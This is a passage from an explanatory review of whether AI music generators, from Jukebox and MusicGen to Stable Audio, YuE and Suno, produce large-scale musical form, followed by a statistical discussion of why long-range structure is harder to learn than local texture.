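By 2026 researchers were generating much longer scores. *Efficient Long-Sequence Diffusion Modeling for Symbolic Music Generation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SMDIM, a diffusion model that works directly on note tokens. It starts with every token masked and fills in the masks over 1,024 steps. One kind of layer, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the music, carries context across all 2,048 tokens. A single attention layer in each block then restores local detail.

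Xu and colleagues compared the model's output with human music on seven features of local texture, including pitch range, note length and note density. For each feature, they measured how much its distribution in the generated pieces overlapped with that in the training collection, where 1 is a perfect match. On POP909, the model averaged 0.885 and human pieces averaged 0.906. On classical piano, the averages were 0.850 and 0.913.

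Xu and colleagues found that the average overlap stayed steady as they lengthened the output from 128 to 2,048 tokens, which they take as a sign of stable quality. But in their analysis of failures, they report that form tends to weaken towards the end of long pieces, where the melody still runs smoothly from note to note but the themes and the overall plan break down. The overlap measure did not detect this. They attribute the weakening to small errors that build up over the denoising steps. That explanation seems incomplete, because each step fills in tokens all over the piece, so such errors ought to damage the opening as much as the close.

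In a listening test, 15 trained musicians also rated 20 clips per model from each collection. SMDIM averaged 7.09 out of 10 on "structural clarity", and the other models averaged between 6.98 and 7.03. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. The musicians rated no human pieces, so it is unclear whether a human piece would score close to 7. The length of the music is also uncertain. The clips lasted about 150 seconds, but the published settings give the generated length as 16 bars, which is 32 seconds at 120 beats a minute.

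Two studies from 2025 included human music, and in both the models came close to it over short spans. In *Generating Piano Music with Transformers*, Lehmkuhl, Ilyés-Kun and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 950 million parameters on 80,000 piano files. Listeners heard 25 generated and 25 human excerpts and could answer "human", "generated" or "unsure". Excluding the unsure answers, they were right 61.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The excerpts were one to two minutes long, long enough for a phrase to return. However, Lehmkuhl and colleagues didn't ask about form or measure it, and they had cut their training files into chunks of about 1,024 tokens, so the model mostly learned from fragments of pieces.

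In *Scaling Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Symbolic Piano Performance*, Bradshaw, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained Aria, the piano model from the player-piano experiment, on 820,944 transcribed recordings, or about 60,000 hours of music. That is more than a thousand times as many files as Dai and colleagues used to train their Music Transformer. Aria's context window holds 8,192 tokens, or roughly 2,700 notes, which is several minutes of playing.

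In a listening test by Bradshaw and colleagues, 46 people with some musical training compared 45-second continuations of the same 15-second openings. Aria beat MusicGen in 49 of 50 comparisons and tied the other. The researchers attribute this to MusicGen's short sliding window, which makes its longer outputs less coherent. Against the human composers' own continuations, Aria won 15 comparisons, lost 17 and tied 9. This result is consistent with no overall preference, but with 32 decided comparisons it is also consistent with a true rate of preference for Aria anywhere from about 30 to 65%. Listeners judged coherence by considering melody, rhythm, harmony and style, and in most pieces 45 seconds is too short to include a bridge and a return.

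In another test, a simple classifier used Aria's internal representations to choose the correct form label from six options for 82% of pieces. This doesn't show that Aria understands form, because the classifier worked from an average over slices of each piece, which discards the order of the slices. The labels must therefore be predictable from texture, much as a left-hand pattern can identify a waltz.

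The strongest sign of form in Aria is still the return of the Spanish-style melody in the player-piano demonstration. A model can produce returns like this by recalling music from its training data. An earlier version of Aria tended to complete famous themes when pianists started them, so Bradshaw and colleagues retrained it on a collection without duplicate recordings of the same works. One of the developers wrote the Spanish melody, and it wasn't in the training data, so Aria can bring back a new tune. As of late 2026, there seems to be no published count of how often it does so, and no comparison with how often a human pianist improvising on the same melody would.

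## Can audio models now produce a whole song with a clear form?

Aria can keep several minutes of piano music in its context because each note takes only about three tokens. Audio takes far more tokens, and for years an audio model's context ended well before a first chorus could return. Generated audio may therefore have had weak form simply because songs were too long for the models. If so, form should appear once a whole song fits in context, without any special mechanism for it. Between 2020 and 2026, the length of music that audio models could handle at once grew from 24 seconds to more than six minutes, which allows a rough test of this explanation.

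### How long is a three-minute song?

Three minutes of CD-quality sound is 7.9 million numbers per channel, so how much of a song fits into a generator's context depends on how much the generator compresses the audio. MusicGen represents a song of that length as 36,000 codes, in 9,000 frames of four. *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023) staggers the four streams of codes so that the model predicts one code from each stream at every step. The song then takes about 9,000 steps, although the model still predicts all 36,000 codes.

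Other developers chose very different rates. *Jukebox* (Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues, 2020) describes an OpenAI system that generated songs with singing. The system compresses sound at three levels of detail and has a window of 8,192 codes at each level. *YuE* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents an open song generator whose main model uses 100 tokens a second, half for the voice and half for the accompaniment. Qwen-Music, a 2026 system that Modrzejewski and colleagues describe, uses 25 tokens a second, which mainly hold pitch and lyrics, and a second model adds the remaining detail.

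Two latent diffusion systems from Stability AI use even lower rates. Stable Audio 2, described in *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (Evans, Zukowski and colleagues, 2024), uses 21.5 latents a second, and *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) uses about 10.8.

The table assumes a window of 8,192 items for every system, the size used by Jukebox, Aria and the early stages of YuE's training. The piano row assumes ten notes a second.

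| What the model reads or refines | Items per second | Three-minute song | Music in 8,192 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano notes (Aria) | 30 | 5,400 | 4 min 33 s |
| Jukebox, most compressed level | 345 | 62,000 | 24 s |
| MusicGen, counting every code | 200 | 36,000 | 41 s |
| MusicGen, one step per frame | 50 | 9,000 | 2 min 44 s |
| YuE, voice and accompaniment | 100 | 18,000 | 1 min 22 s |
| Qwen-Music | 25 | 4,500 | 5 min 28 s |
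| Stable Audio 2 | 21.5 | 3,900 | 6 min 20 s |
| Stable Audio 3 | 10.8 | 1,900 | 12 min 40 s |

A shorter sequence can hold as much information as a longer one. Stable Audio 3 uses half as many latents per second as Stable Audio 2, but each contains 256 numbers instead of 64, so it stores twice as many numbers per second. Attention still takes less computation because the model has fewer latents to compare.

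Heavy compression can still lose detail. The Stable Audio 2 autoencoder scored 7.1 decibels on a measure of how closely the decoded waveform matches the original, compared with 8.6 for its predecessor, which used twice as many latents a second. Evans and colleagues accepted that loss to fit a whole song into one window.

### Windows shorter than the gap between choruses

To make a song longer than 24 seconds, Jukebox moves its window forward by half and continues, so it always has between 12 and 24 seconds of earlier music to work from. The bridge of "I Want to Hold Your Hand" lasts 19 seconds, and after one that long, Jukebox would have at most the last five seconds of the main tune left to copy.

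Dhariwal and colleagues trained Jukebox on 1.2 million songs and judged its output by ear. Harmony and texture stayed consistent as the window moved, but they wrote that "we would never hear choruses or melodies that repeat" and attributed this to the short context. When they prompted Jukebox with 12 seconds of a real song, even the continuations that began close to the original moved to entirely new material after about 30 seconds.

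The songs still had plausible openings and endings. During training, each excerpt came with a timing signal that gave the song's total length, the excerpt's starting point and the fraction of the song that had already played. A model can learn from this signal that applause or a slow warm-up belongs near the start and a fade-out near the end, without using any of the music in between. The signal isn't enough to bring back a chorus, because a chorus has different notes in each song.

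The length explanation does not fit the developers' observation that they heard no antecedent–consequent pairs, in which one phrase sounds like a question and the next like its answer. Two four-bar phrases at 120 beats a minute last 16 seconds, which fits inside Jukebox's window, so Jukebox seems to have failed to produce a kind of form that its context could hold. However, the developers based this on listening and did not count such pairs.

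Copet and colleagues trained MusicGen on 20,000 hours of licensed music, using 30-second crops cut at random from full tracks. Few crops of that length can contain a section, a contrasting section and a return. The main test used ten-second clips, so it could not reveal a weakness in large-scale form. On that test, the largest MusicGen scored 84.8 out of 100 for overall quality and its best rival scored 80.5.

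*Large Language Models* (Atassi, 2024) describes the output of deep-learning models beyond one minute as either unpleasantly repetitive or directionless. A short context window can cause both faults, because it leaves the model either to repeat the last half-minute or to move on without returning to earlier material.

### Refining the whole piece at once

Developers of diffusion models lengthened their clips in stages. *Fast Timing-Conditioned Latent Audio Diffusion* (2024) reached 95 seconds, using learned timing signals like Jukebox's to control the length. Stable Audio 2 then reached 4 minutes 45 seconds, which covers most popular songs. Evans and colleagues argued that form would emerge if the model trained on long enough stretches of music, and they left out the extra layer of coarse "semantic" tokens that some earlier work had considered necessary to guide the detail and keep long pieces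 coherent.

Refining the whole clip avoids one kind of drift. A model that slides a short window forward builds each stretch of music on its own recent output, so small changes add up. If the tempo shifted at random by about one beat per minute each time the window advanced 15 seconds, it would shift 16 times in four minutes. The typical total change would be the square root of 16, or four beats per minute, and nothing in the window would pull the tempo back. Exposure bias, which arises because models train on real music but must continue their own imperfect output, can make this drift worse.

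A diffusion model avoids this drift because it updates the whole clip at every step. Early steps work on a clip that is nearly all noise, so they can settle only broad features, such as the tempo and key of the whole piece. Later steps fill in the detail. Other faults can remain; for example, Xu and colleagues found that their diffusion model's scores weakened towards the end.

Evans and colleagues asked 26 music producers and researchers to rate the result's musical structure from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The numbers after ± are standard deviations.

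| Rating for structure | 2-minute pieces | 4 min 45 s pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Audio 2 | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 4.0 ± 1.0 |
| MusicGen | 2.4 ± 0.7 | 2.1 ± 0.7 |
| Human music | 4.3 ± 0.8 | not tested |

The model with the longer window scored far higher, and its full-length pieces came close to the rating of human music. But Evans and colleagues chose the test pieces by hand, two for each condition. They picked outstanding results from their own model and had trouble finding any coherent ones from MusicGen. The ratings therefore reflect Stable Audio 2's best output rather than its typical output. The human pieces were also all two minutes long, so the longer pieces' score of 4.0 can't be compared with a rating of human music of the same length.

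Evans and colleagues also plotted self-similarity matrices for randomly chosen pieces in five genres, from rock to classical, next to matrices for real recordings. Some late sections of the Stable Audio 2 pieces matched early ones, as in real music. In MusicGen's pieces, early sections rarely returned, or the music got stuck in a loop in the middle or at the end. This is fairer evidence than the listening test because nobody hand-picked the pieces, but the researchers only inspected the plots and reported no structureness scores.

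The method also requires a lot of computation. At 21.5 latents a second, a piece of 4 minutes 45 seconds has about 6,100 latents, so each layer must compare roughly 38 million pairs at each of the model's 100 denoising steps. Stable Audio 2 still needed only 13 seconds to generate a full-length piece, while MusicGen, which must generate one time step after another, needed almost 13 minutes. Training takes far more computation, with 85,000 GPU-hours for the diffusion network alone.

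The length must also be set before generation starts. Earlier systems generated the full window and filled the unused part with silence, so Stable Audio 2.5 took 0.85 seconds to produce either 20 or 190 seconds of music. When Evans and colleagues had it generate only 20 seconds, without the silence, its Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), which measures how far the statistics of generated audio are from those of real audio, rose from 0.15 to 0.73. Stable Audio 3 avoids most of this waste because it was trained on clips of many lengths. Its medium version takes 0.62 seconds to generate a 20-second clip and 1.31 seconds to generate a 380-second one.

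Extending a piece is harder than filling a gap in it. Evans and colleagues gave the large Stable Audio 3 model two-minute tracks that were missing either a short passage or everything after the opening. For a missing passage, the FAD of the new music was 0.040 and its similarity to the original was 0.88, where 1 would be identical. For a continuation, the figures were 0.078 and 0.67. They attribute the difference to the missing context on one side, which leaves the music free to drift. That is plausible, but the model also had to generate at least 96 seconds for a continuation, compared with 2 to 24 seconds for a gap.

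### The window grew and the training music did not

Listeners rated the structure of Stable Audio 2's two-minute pieces 3.5 and that of its full-length pieces 4.0, although the same model produced both with the same window. If the window alone determined form, the shorter pieces should have been at least as good. Evans and colleagues suggest that much of the two-minute music in the training set consisted of repetitive loops, so the model learned to give two-minute tracks little form. The ratings vary so much that the difference may be partly chance, but the suggestion fits what happened when the window grew again.

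Stable Audio 3 can generate up to 6 minutes 20 seconds of instrumental music in one pass. The large version's FAD was nearly the same at 120 seconds (0.101) and 190 seconds (0.100), but rose to 0.131 at 380 seconds. Its CLAP score, which measures how well the sound matches the text prompt, fell from 0.39 at 120 seconds to 0.28 at 380. After informal listening, Evans and colleagues concluded that most of the long training pieces were ambient or classical, so requesting a long piece could push the model towards those genres regardless of the prompt.

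Both systems trained on music from AudioSparx, a stock-music library. To learn to produce a six-minute rock song, a model needs training examples of that length. But more than 90% of the tracks used for Stable Audio 2 fit within 4 minutes 45 seconds, so the larger window of Stable Audio 3 could bring in few longer tracks from that library.

There is also no rating of form for Stable Audio 3 to compare with its predecessor's. In its listening test, 14 people scored two-minute pieces for sound quality, match to the prompt and musicality, which the researchers defined as coherent melodies and harmonies. The large version scored 4.30 out of 5 for musicality, up from 3.70 for Stable Audio 2.5. That is a clear gain in melody and harmony, but the pieces were less than a third as long as the model can generate.

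### What lyrics and section labels supply

The music discussed so far has been mostly instrumental. Song generators also receive lyrics, usually with labels such as "verse" and "chorus". A user who supplies a verse, a chorus, a second verse, the same chorus, a bridge and the chorus again has already given the model the order of sections, ABABCB. The repeated words also show where the same tune should return. The lyrics don't determine how the chorus sounds, how the verse leads into it or whether the later choruses keep its melody, so the model still has to supply these.

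To train YuE, Yuan and colleagues used a program to divide songs into labelled sections, about 14 per song and mostly under 30 seconds each. They arranged each song as a series of blocks, each containing a section's label, lyrics and audio. When YuE finishes the audio for one section, the software inserts the next label and lyrics from the user's text. The model can therefore choose when a section ends, but it can't skip or add sections.

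Yuan and colleagues adopted this layout because enlarging the context had failed. At first they put all the lyrics before the audio. The lyrics' influence began to fade after about 3,000 tokens, which is 30 seconds of music when voice and accompaniment have separate tokens. It disappeared after 6,000 tokens, even in models trained with a window of 16,000. Training on gradually longer excerpts didn't help, and neither did changing how the model encodes position.

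The researchers compared the layouts by using a speech recogniser to check the sung words every 30 seconds, up to two and a half minutes. Placing the lyrics next to the matching audio gave the lowest error rate throughout. Increasing the model's size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters also cut the error rate, from about 70% of words to about 20%. These results concern lyrics, not melodies, but they show that a model can fail to use information that is in its context window.

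YuE's window also doesn't hold its longest songs. Yuan and colleagues doubled it to 16,384 tokens late in training, enough for about 164 seconds with separate voice and accompaniment, but a five-minute song takes 30,000 tokens. A chorus can still keep returning as long as the window covers the gap between one chorus and the next, because each chorus can copy the one before it. The window is long enough for this if choruses come about a minute apart. The ending would be harder to connect with an introduction that has already left the window.

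Comparing the systems helps to separate the effect of lyrics from the effect of the window.

| System | Music in the window | Lyrics given | Section labels given | Evidence about returning sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jukebox | 24 s | Yes | No | Developers never heard a chorus repeat |
| MusicGen | 30 s | No | No | Early sections rarely return, or the music loops |
| Stable Audio 2 | 4 min 45 s | No | No | Some late sections match early ones |
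| YuE | about 2 min 44 s | Yes | Yes | Strong ratings for clear structure among 2025 systems |

Jukebox received lyrics and still never repeated a chorus, so lyrics don't bring a melody back when the earlier melody is outside the model's context window. Stable Audio 2 had no lyrics or section labels, yet its sections sometimes returned. These results suggest that the context window mattered more for repetition than lyrics or labels, and that its length was the main obstacle for audio models until about 2024. The evidence is not conclusive, because the systems differ in size, training data and method. None of these studies tested whether a piece builds up to its chorus or prepares its ending, so they offer little evidence about development towards a goal.

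Labels can give an instrumental piece a form too. In *Integrating Text-to-Music Models with Language Models* (2024), ChatGPT divides a 150-second piece into parts, sets the length of each, writes a prompt for it, and specifies which earlier musical elements should return. MusicGen then produces the sound. Atassi reports that people found two-and-a-half-minute pieces from another adapted model as pleasant as its training music, which is encouraging but doesn't measure their form.

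No published study seems to have run the test that would settle the matter, which is to give one model the same requests with and without section labels and score the form of the results. The nearest evidence comes from the Stable Audio 3 listening test, which gave two song generators, ACE-Step 1.5 and DiffRhythm 2, instrumental prompts with no lyrics. They scored 3.15 and 2.60 for musicality, against 4.30 for the large Stable Audio 3. Song generators may depend on their lyrics, but the test had no version with lyrics for comparison, and the developers of a rival system ran it.

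### Where commercial systems stand

Suno, one of the best-known commercial song generators, released version 6 on 9 September 2026. In *Introducing v6*, its chief executive, Shulman (2026), writes that the new models understand more of the language musicians use, including terms for structure, and that users can change one section of a song, for example by giving the chorus to a gospel choir, and keep the rest. The announcement doesn't explain how the models work or how much of a song they process at once. It also contains no measurements of form, so the company's claims can't show whether v6 handles form better than its predecessors did.

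The best outside evidence dates from January 2025, when Yuan and colleagues had 40 researchers compare YuE with four commercial systems (Suno v4, Udio, Hailuo and Tiangong). Each system made 42 full-length songs from the same prompts. The judges heard the songs in pairs, without knowing which system had made them, and clarity of song structure was one of the criteria. Suno v4 won on every aspect of musical quality, including structure, while YuE's structure and arrangement were strong compared with the other systems.

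YuE's developers had no reason to favour Suno, so the result is credible, although it applies to a version two generations old. Suno v4 arranged its sections more clearly than its rivals did, but the test included no human songs, so it doesn't show how close Suno came to a professional songwriter. The prompts also gave the systems a lot of help, since each combined rewritten lyrics from a real song with a 30-second chorus from the original recording as a reference. In a separate test of YuE, adding such a reference raised its share of wins for musicality from 21% to 63%.

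Newer rivals differ in method as well as size. The *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that plans the music explicitly before it produces the sound, as many recent song generators do. Developers use different training data, prompts and listeners, so their results are hard to compare. Modrzejewski and colleagues find that the field still has no standard way to evaluate full songs with lyrics, although it now has expert-annotated benchmarks and models trained as judges.

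Published Suno songs can't fill this gap, because users choose which ones to share and can now repair a weak bridge or replace a chorus before sharing them. They show what people can make with the system. A fair estimate of how well the system handles form would need the same listeners to rate a random sample of unedited songs and a matching set of human ones.

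## Why is long-range structure statistically harder to learn than local texture?

Some of the difficulty of learning long-range structure may come from the music itself. Notes far apart usually carry less information about each other than neighbouring notes do, and any collection contains far fewer complete pieces than bars. A short context window explains why Jukebox never repeated a chorus, but not why models that process a whole piece at once still handle individual bars better than overall form.

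### How dependence fades in a chain and in a tree

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one item in a sequence reduces uncertainty about another. For two notes *d* steps apart, it is

$$I(d)=\sum_{a,b}P_d(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{P_d(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P_d(a,b)$ is the probability of finding note *a* and, *d* steps later, note *b*. If the two notes are independent, every logarithm is zero and so is the sum. Chen-Plotkin, Kulkarni and Bassett (2025), in *Predictability and Statistical Memory in Classical Sonatas and Quartets*, give some simple patterns as illustrations. In a trill, which alternates between two notes, any note determines all the later ones, so the mutual information is as high as it can be at every distance. In a line of descending triplets, it peaks at distances of three, six and nine notes.

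In most music, the statistical dependence between two notes weakens as they get farther apart, and how fast it weakens depends on the process that generates the sequence. Suppose a sequence has only two symbols, and each one copies the symbol before it 95% of the time and flips otherwise. Neighbouring symbols then have a correlation of 0.9. Each further step multiplies the correlation by 0.9, so symbols 64 steps apart have a correlation of 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.001.

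Now suppose a tree generates the sequence, using the same two symbols. A single symbol at the top produces two children, each of which copies it 95% of the time. Each child produces two children of its own, and so on until the bottom row forms the sequence. Two symbols in that row depend on each other only through their nearest common ancestor. If that ancestor is seven levels up, the symbols are 64 steps apart on average. The path between them through the tree has 14 links, so their correlation is 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23.

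| Average distance | Correlation in the chain | Levels up to the common ancestor | Correlation in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 4 | 0.43 |
| 64 | 0.001 | 7 | 0.23 |
| 512 | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 10 | 0.12 |

Doubling the distance $d$ squares the correlation in the chain, so it decays exponentially, as $0.9^d$. In the tree, doubling the distance adds only two links, which always multiplies the correlation by 0.81, so it decays as a power law, roughly $0.81\,d^{-0.30}$. For two equally common symbols with a small correlation ρ, the mutual information is about $\rho^2/(2\ln 2)$ bits. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) uses this formula for a tree of this kind. At 64 steps, the mutual information is about a millionth of a bit in the chain and 0.04 bits in the tree.

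In a piece of music, the levels of the tree would be sections, phrases and motifs. Two bars at opposite ends of a chorus may be 15 seconds apart, but both inherit the chorus's key, loudness and instruments, so only a few links separate them.

The tree doesn't account for repeated tunes, though, because each branch grows independently of the others. A plan of verse, chorus, verse, chorus would produce two choruses with different tunes. For the same tune to return, the later passage has to depend directly on the earlier one.

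### Lin and Tegmark's argument

Lin and Tegmark (2017) proved both halves of this contrast in general form in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*. In a Markov chain, where the next symbol depends only on the current state, mutual information can never follow a power law. It normally falls with distance $d$ as $\lambda_2^{2d}$, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities (0.9 in the example above). Adding hidden states doesn't help. A longer memory would help in principle, but with four symbols and a memory of 1,000 steps, the table would need more than 10⁶⁰² entries. Some context-free grammars, whose rules replace each unit with smaller ones regardless of its surroundings, do produce power laws.

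Lin and Tegmark measured mutual information in real sequences and found that it fell roughly as a power law with distance in English and French text, human DNA and Bach's Partita No. 2. They reduced the Partita to 5,727 notes of twelve pitch classes. They also trained a three-layer LSTM on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia and used it to generate a megabyte of text. This text matched Wikipedia's mutual information between nearby characters but had much less at long range. At separations of about five characters or more, a Markov model based on pairs of characters captured less than a fifth as much mutual information as the LSTM, even though the Markov model had about a thousand times as many parameters.

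Shen (2019), in *Mutual Information Scaling and Expressive Power of Sequence Models*, trained networks on artificial sequences whose mutual information followed a known power law. In plain recurrent networks, mutual information fell exponentially with distance, and widening the network stopped helping once dependence reached about 100 steps. LSTMs did much better, and a single-layer Transformer with only 16 hidden units reproduced the power law quite well within its context window. At distances well beyond that window, however, Shen notes that dependence must again fall exponentially. The same limit applies to MusicGen once it slides its 30-second window forward.

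If music had the tree structure of the artificial languages that Kühn and Rosenow studied, ordinary sampling noise would not be enough to destroy its long-range dependence. Their main language was built on a tree ten levels deep and produced sequences of 1,024 symbols. They computed the exact probability of each next symbol, to rule out training error, and sampled at a range of temperatures. Higher temperatures, which make the choice of symbol more random, weakened the correlations and made them fade faster, but a power law described the decay better than an exponential in every case. The test is less decisive at high temperatures, where as few as three levels of the tree stood out from the noise.

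### Does a power law mean there is a tree?

A tree produces a power law, but other processes can too. Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, tested the steps of Lin and Tegmark's argument on the grammatical structure of English and Japanese sentences. The argument assumes that correlation falls exponentially with distance in the tree, but in real sentences it fell as a power law. It also assumes balanced trees, in which the number of words between two items grows exponentially with their distance in the tree, but sentences branch so strongly to one side that the number of words grew more slowly than the tree distance. Finally, it assumes that the children of two nodes are independent once the types of those nodes are fixed, and they weren't.

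Sentences have a hierarchy and a power law, but the hierarchy doesn't produce the power law in the way Lin and Tegmark proposed. Nakaishi and colleagues studied only single sentences and leave open whether Lin and Tegmark's argument works for whole texts. The argument might fit music better in one respect, because four-bar phrases and eight-bar sections make a more balanced tree than a sentence does. But its independence assumption looks less plausible for music than for language, since composers repeat themselves so much.

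The measurements on text are also disputed. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) repeated the Wikipedia calculation and found an exponential fall that almost levelled off after about ten characters. It concluded that text does have long-range correlation, but that this curve is a poor way to show it.

Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, raise a more basic objection to comparing single tokens. In a sequence that repeats one symbol forever, every pair of positions has maximal mutual information, although each symbol only copies its neighbour. A drone or a loop would score just as high, much as one bar played eight times beat AABA on the fitness score.

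Some researchers prefer to cut a stretch of text into two halves and measure how much information the halves share. Estimating this takes a good model of the language, so they used large language models. The shared information grew as a power of the text's length, over thousands of tokens.

Because of this growth, a model needs more memory for longer texts. Any information it carries from the first half of a text to the second must be in its memory at the midpoint, and a memory of fixed size holds a fixed number of bits. To keep up, the memory must grow at least as fast as the shared information. A Transformer's memory does, because it keeps a record of every earlier token in its window, but that of a fixed-size recurrent network does not. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-2-style Transformers with Mamba, a newer design with a fixed-size memory, on books cut into sequences of 4,096 tokens.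 A Transformer and a Mamba model of about the same size predicted equally well early in the sequence, but the Transformer predicted better later on.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that a model will use what it stores. YuE, for example, lost track of lyrics that were still inside its window.

In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) measured how well four open language models predicted books and scientific papers given different amounts of context. Predictions improved with every doubling of the context, from tens of bytes to hundreds of thousands. In the books, each doubling saved about 80% as many bits as the one before. Since each doubling also adds twice as much text as the one before, an extra byte of context saved only about 40% as many bits as in the previous doubling.

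The shared information between adjacent passages grew as a power of their length, with an exponent between 0.56 and 0.66. When Lufkin and colleagues rescaled the curves for passages of different lengths, the curves coincided, which is a much stricter test than checking for a straight line on a graph. In computer code, by contrast, the gain from each doubling of length stayed level up to about a kilobyte and then fell, and in formal mathematical proofs it peaked at a few hundred bytes.

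More distant text keeps improving a model's predictions, but each additional token helps less, so the model gains most by learning nearby patterns. Nobody appears to have measured this on songs. The closest work is Fathi's experiment with small models, where most of the gain on classical music came within six bars of context.

### Do correlations in music reach as far as its form?

Physicists have looked for long-range correlation in music since the work of Voss and Clarke, who reported that its loudness and pitch fluctuate as "1/*f* noise". In such a signal, the strength of a fluctuation is inversely proportional to its frequency, and correlations fade extremely slowly. *The Nature and Perception of Fluctuations in Human Musical Rhythms* recounts that most listeners found random melodies with 1/*f* fluctuations more pleasing than ones with no correlation or only short-range correlation.

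Nelias and Geisel (2024), in *Stochastic properties of musical time series*, point out that Voss and Clarke worked from the audio of entire recordings. Voss and Clarke estimated pitch roughly, by counting how often the sound wave crosses zero. The slowest fluctuations they measured lasted hours, longer than almost any piece, so these can't reflect the form of a single song.

Studies of written notes give less uniform results. *Scalings of Pitches in Music* found power laws in 25 songs and several piano pieces, with exponents that changed at the length of a beat, a bar and a stanza. *A Statistical Physics View of Pitch Fluctuations in the Classical Music* found power-law correlations in the sizes of pitch changes for five composers from Bach to Chopin. In *Multiple scaling behaviour and nonlinear traits in music scores*, a single power law fitted 38% of compositions, while 53% had two scaling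 regimes, usually with stronger correlation at short range.

Nelias and Geisel analysed 99 classical scores and 454 jazz solos using a method that can detect the slowest fluctuations a piece's length allows. Pitch correlations typically followed a power law up to a cutoff and then vanished. The cutoff lay between 4 and 100 quarter notes, or 2 to 50 seconds at 120 beats a minute. It was around 10 quarter notes in many movements by Bach and around 40 in Mozart. A cutoff appeared in 440 of the jazz solos and in every classical movement longer than 1,200 quarter notes. This suggests that the pure power laws in some shorter pieces are an effect of their length.

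On this evidence, pitch correlation in most pieces fades out within a phrase or a section, too short a distance to reflect large-scale form. In a tree whose dependence continued to the top, the correlation would extend beyond that distance.

But pitch correlation measures only whether high notes tend to go with high notes at a certain distance, so it would largely miss a theme that came back in another key or after irregular gaps. Cutoffs were longer in longer pieces, and Nelias and Geisel suggest this is because composers keep returning to earlier themes and varying them.

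Mutual information would detect more kinds of dependence, but single pieces are too short to estimate it well. Chen-Plotkin and colleagues computed it for classical sonatas and quartets at distances of one to ten notes. Exponential decay fitted well, with an average R² between 0.82 and 0.96 depending on the composer and genre. But ten notes span only two or three bars, which is too short a range to distinguish exponential from power-law decay.

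At longer distances, chance patterns can outweigh real dependence. With 1,000 notes and twelve pitch classes, estimating mutual information by counting note pairs gives about 0.09 bits even when the notes are independent. That is more than twice the 0.04 bits in the tree example at 64 steps. A model that learns from a handful of pieces has the same problem, since it can't easily tell weak long-range dependence from coincidence.

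The evidence that music is hierarchical therefore comes mainly from what theorists hear and from the nested repetition that Dai and colleagues counted in songs, and correlation curves add little to it.

### One song contains one form

Cao and Xu (2020) make a separate argument about text in *Better Long-Range Dependency By Bootstrapping A Mutual Information Regularizer*. Any collection of text contains many examples of short patterns. Long-range patterns involve more items at once, so learning them takes more examples, but the collection contains fewer. Because the shortage is in the data, they conclude that better architecture or optimisation can't fully overcome it.

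A 96-bar song at 120 beats a minute lasts just over three minutes. With two melody notes to a beat, four-bar phrases and eight-bar sections, it has 768 melody notes but only 24 phrases and 12 sections.

| What a model could learn from | One song | 909 songs (the size of POP909) | A million songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from note to note | 767 | 697,000 | 767 million |
| Steps from bar to bar | 95 | 86,000 | 95 million |
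| Steps from phrase to phrase | 23 | 21,000 | 23 million |
| Steps from section to section | 11 | 10,000 | 11 million |
| Complete forms | 1 | 909 | 1 million |

Distinguishing a correlation ρ from zero takes roughly 4/ρ² independent pairs. For symbols 64 steps apart, that is 2.9 million pairs in the chain but only 76 in the tree. At 512 steps the tree still takes only 271, but pairs from the same sequence are not independent. In a sequence of 1,024 symbols, all the pairs that straddle the midpoint depend on the same top symbol, so thousands of them provide little more information than one independent pair. Even if each sequence supplied only one useful pair, a few hundred sequences would be enough to detect that the two halves are related.

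A large collection removes the shortage of examples for the order of sections alone. If one song in a hundred follows a particular section order, POP909 would contain about nine examples of it, and Jukebox's 1.2 million training songs would contain about 12,000.

Exact repetition is even easier to learn, because every repeated note is an example of the same rule. A song with three identical eight-bar choruses, at two notes a beat, gives a model 128 examples in which copying an earlier passage correctly predicts the next note.

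The argument still holds where each case is different. In K. 310, Mozart twice avoids a cadence before completing it, a pattern that involves dozens of notes together, and no other piece repeats those notes. The number of examples can also be limited. Chen-Plotkin and colleagues collected 45 files of Mozart sonata movements, and Mozart wrote only about 50 such movements for solo piano.

A large collection also helps only if training keeps the songs whole, which MusicGen's 30-second crops did not.

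Results on real models fit this account loosely. Aria, which could bring back a new melody, had over a thousand times as many training pieces as the Music Transformer that Dai and colleagues found unable to repeat its phrases. The two models also differ in size and context length, so the difference can't be credited to the number of pieces alone.

### Do networks learn short patterns first?

Artificial tree languages allow a cleaner test because researchers know the correct answer at every level. In *How transformers learn structured data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) generated sequences of 16 symbols from a tree with four levels. They trained a Transformer to fill in hidden symbols or to name the symbol at the top. They also calculated the best possible predictions for the full tree and for versions with the upper levels removed, in which distant blocks of symbols were almost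 unrelated.

The Transformer learned the hierarchy from the bottom up. Early in training, its predictions were closest to those for the most heavily cut tree. They then moved towards versions with more levels intact, and by the end nearly matched the exact answer for the full tree.

*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) describes the same staged learning in networks that predict the last token of a sequence. The loss falls in steps, with a plateau between one level of the tree and the next. At each plateau, the loss is about what a model would get by treating blocks of 2, 4, 8 or more tokens as independent. A music model on such a plateau would generate blocks that were each correct but unrelated to one another.

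Older experiments found the same order in LSTMs, which learned short-range dependencies first and built longer ones on top of them, according to *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024). In *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026), networks learned the hierarchy from local statistics alone, though only for trees in which every branch has the same depth.

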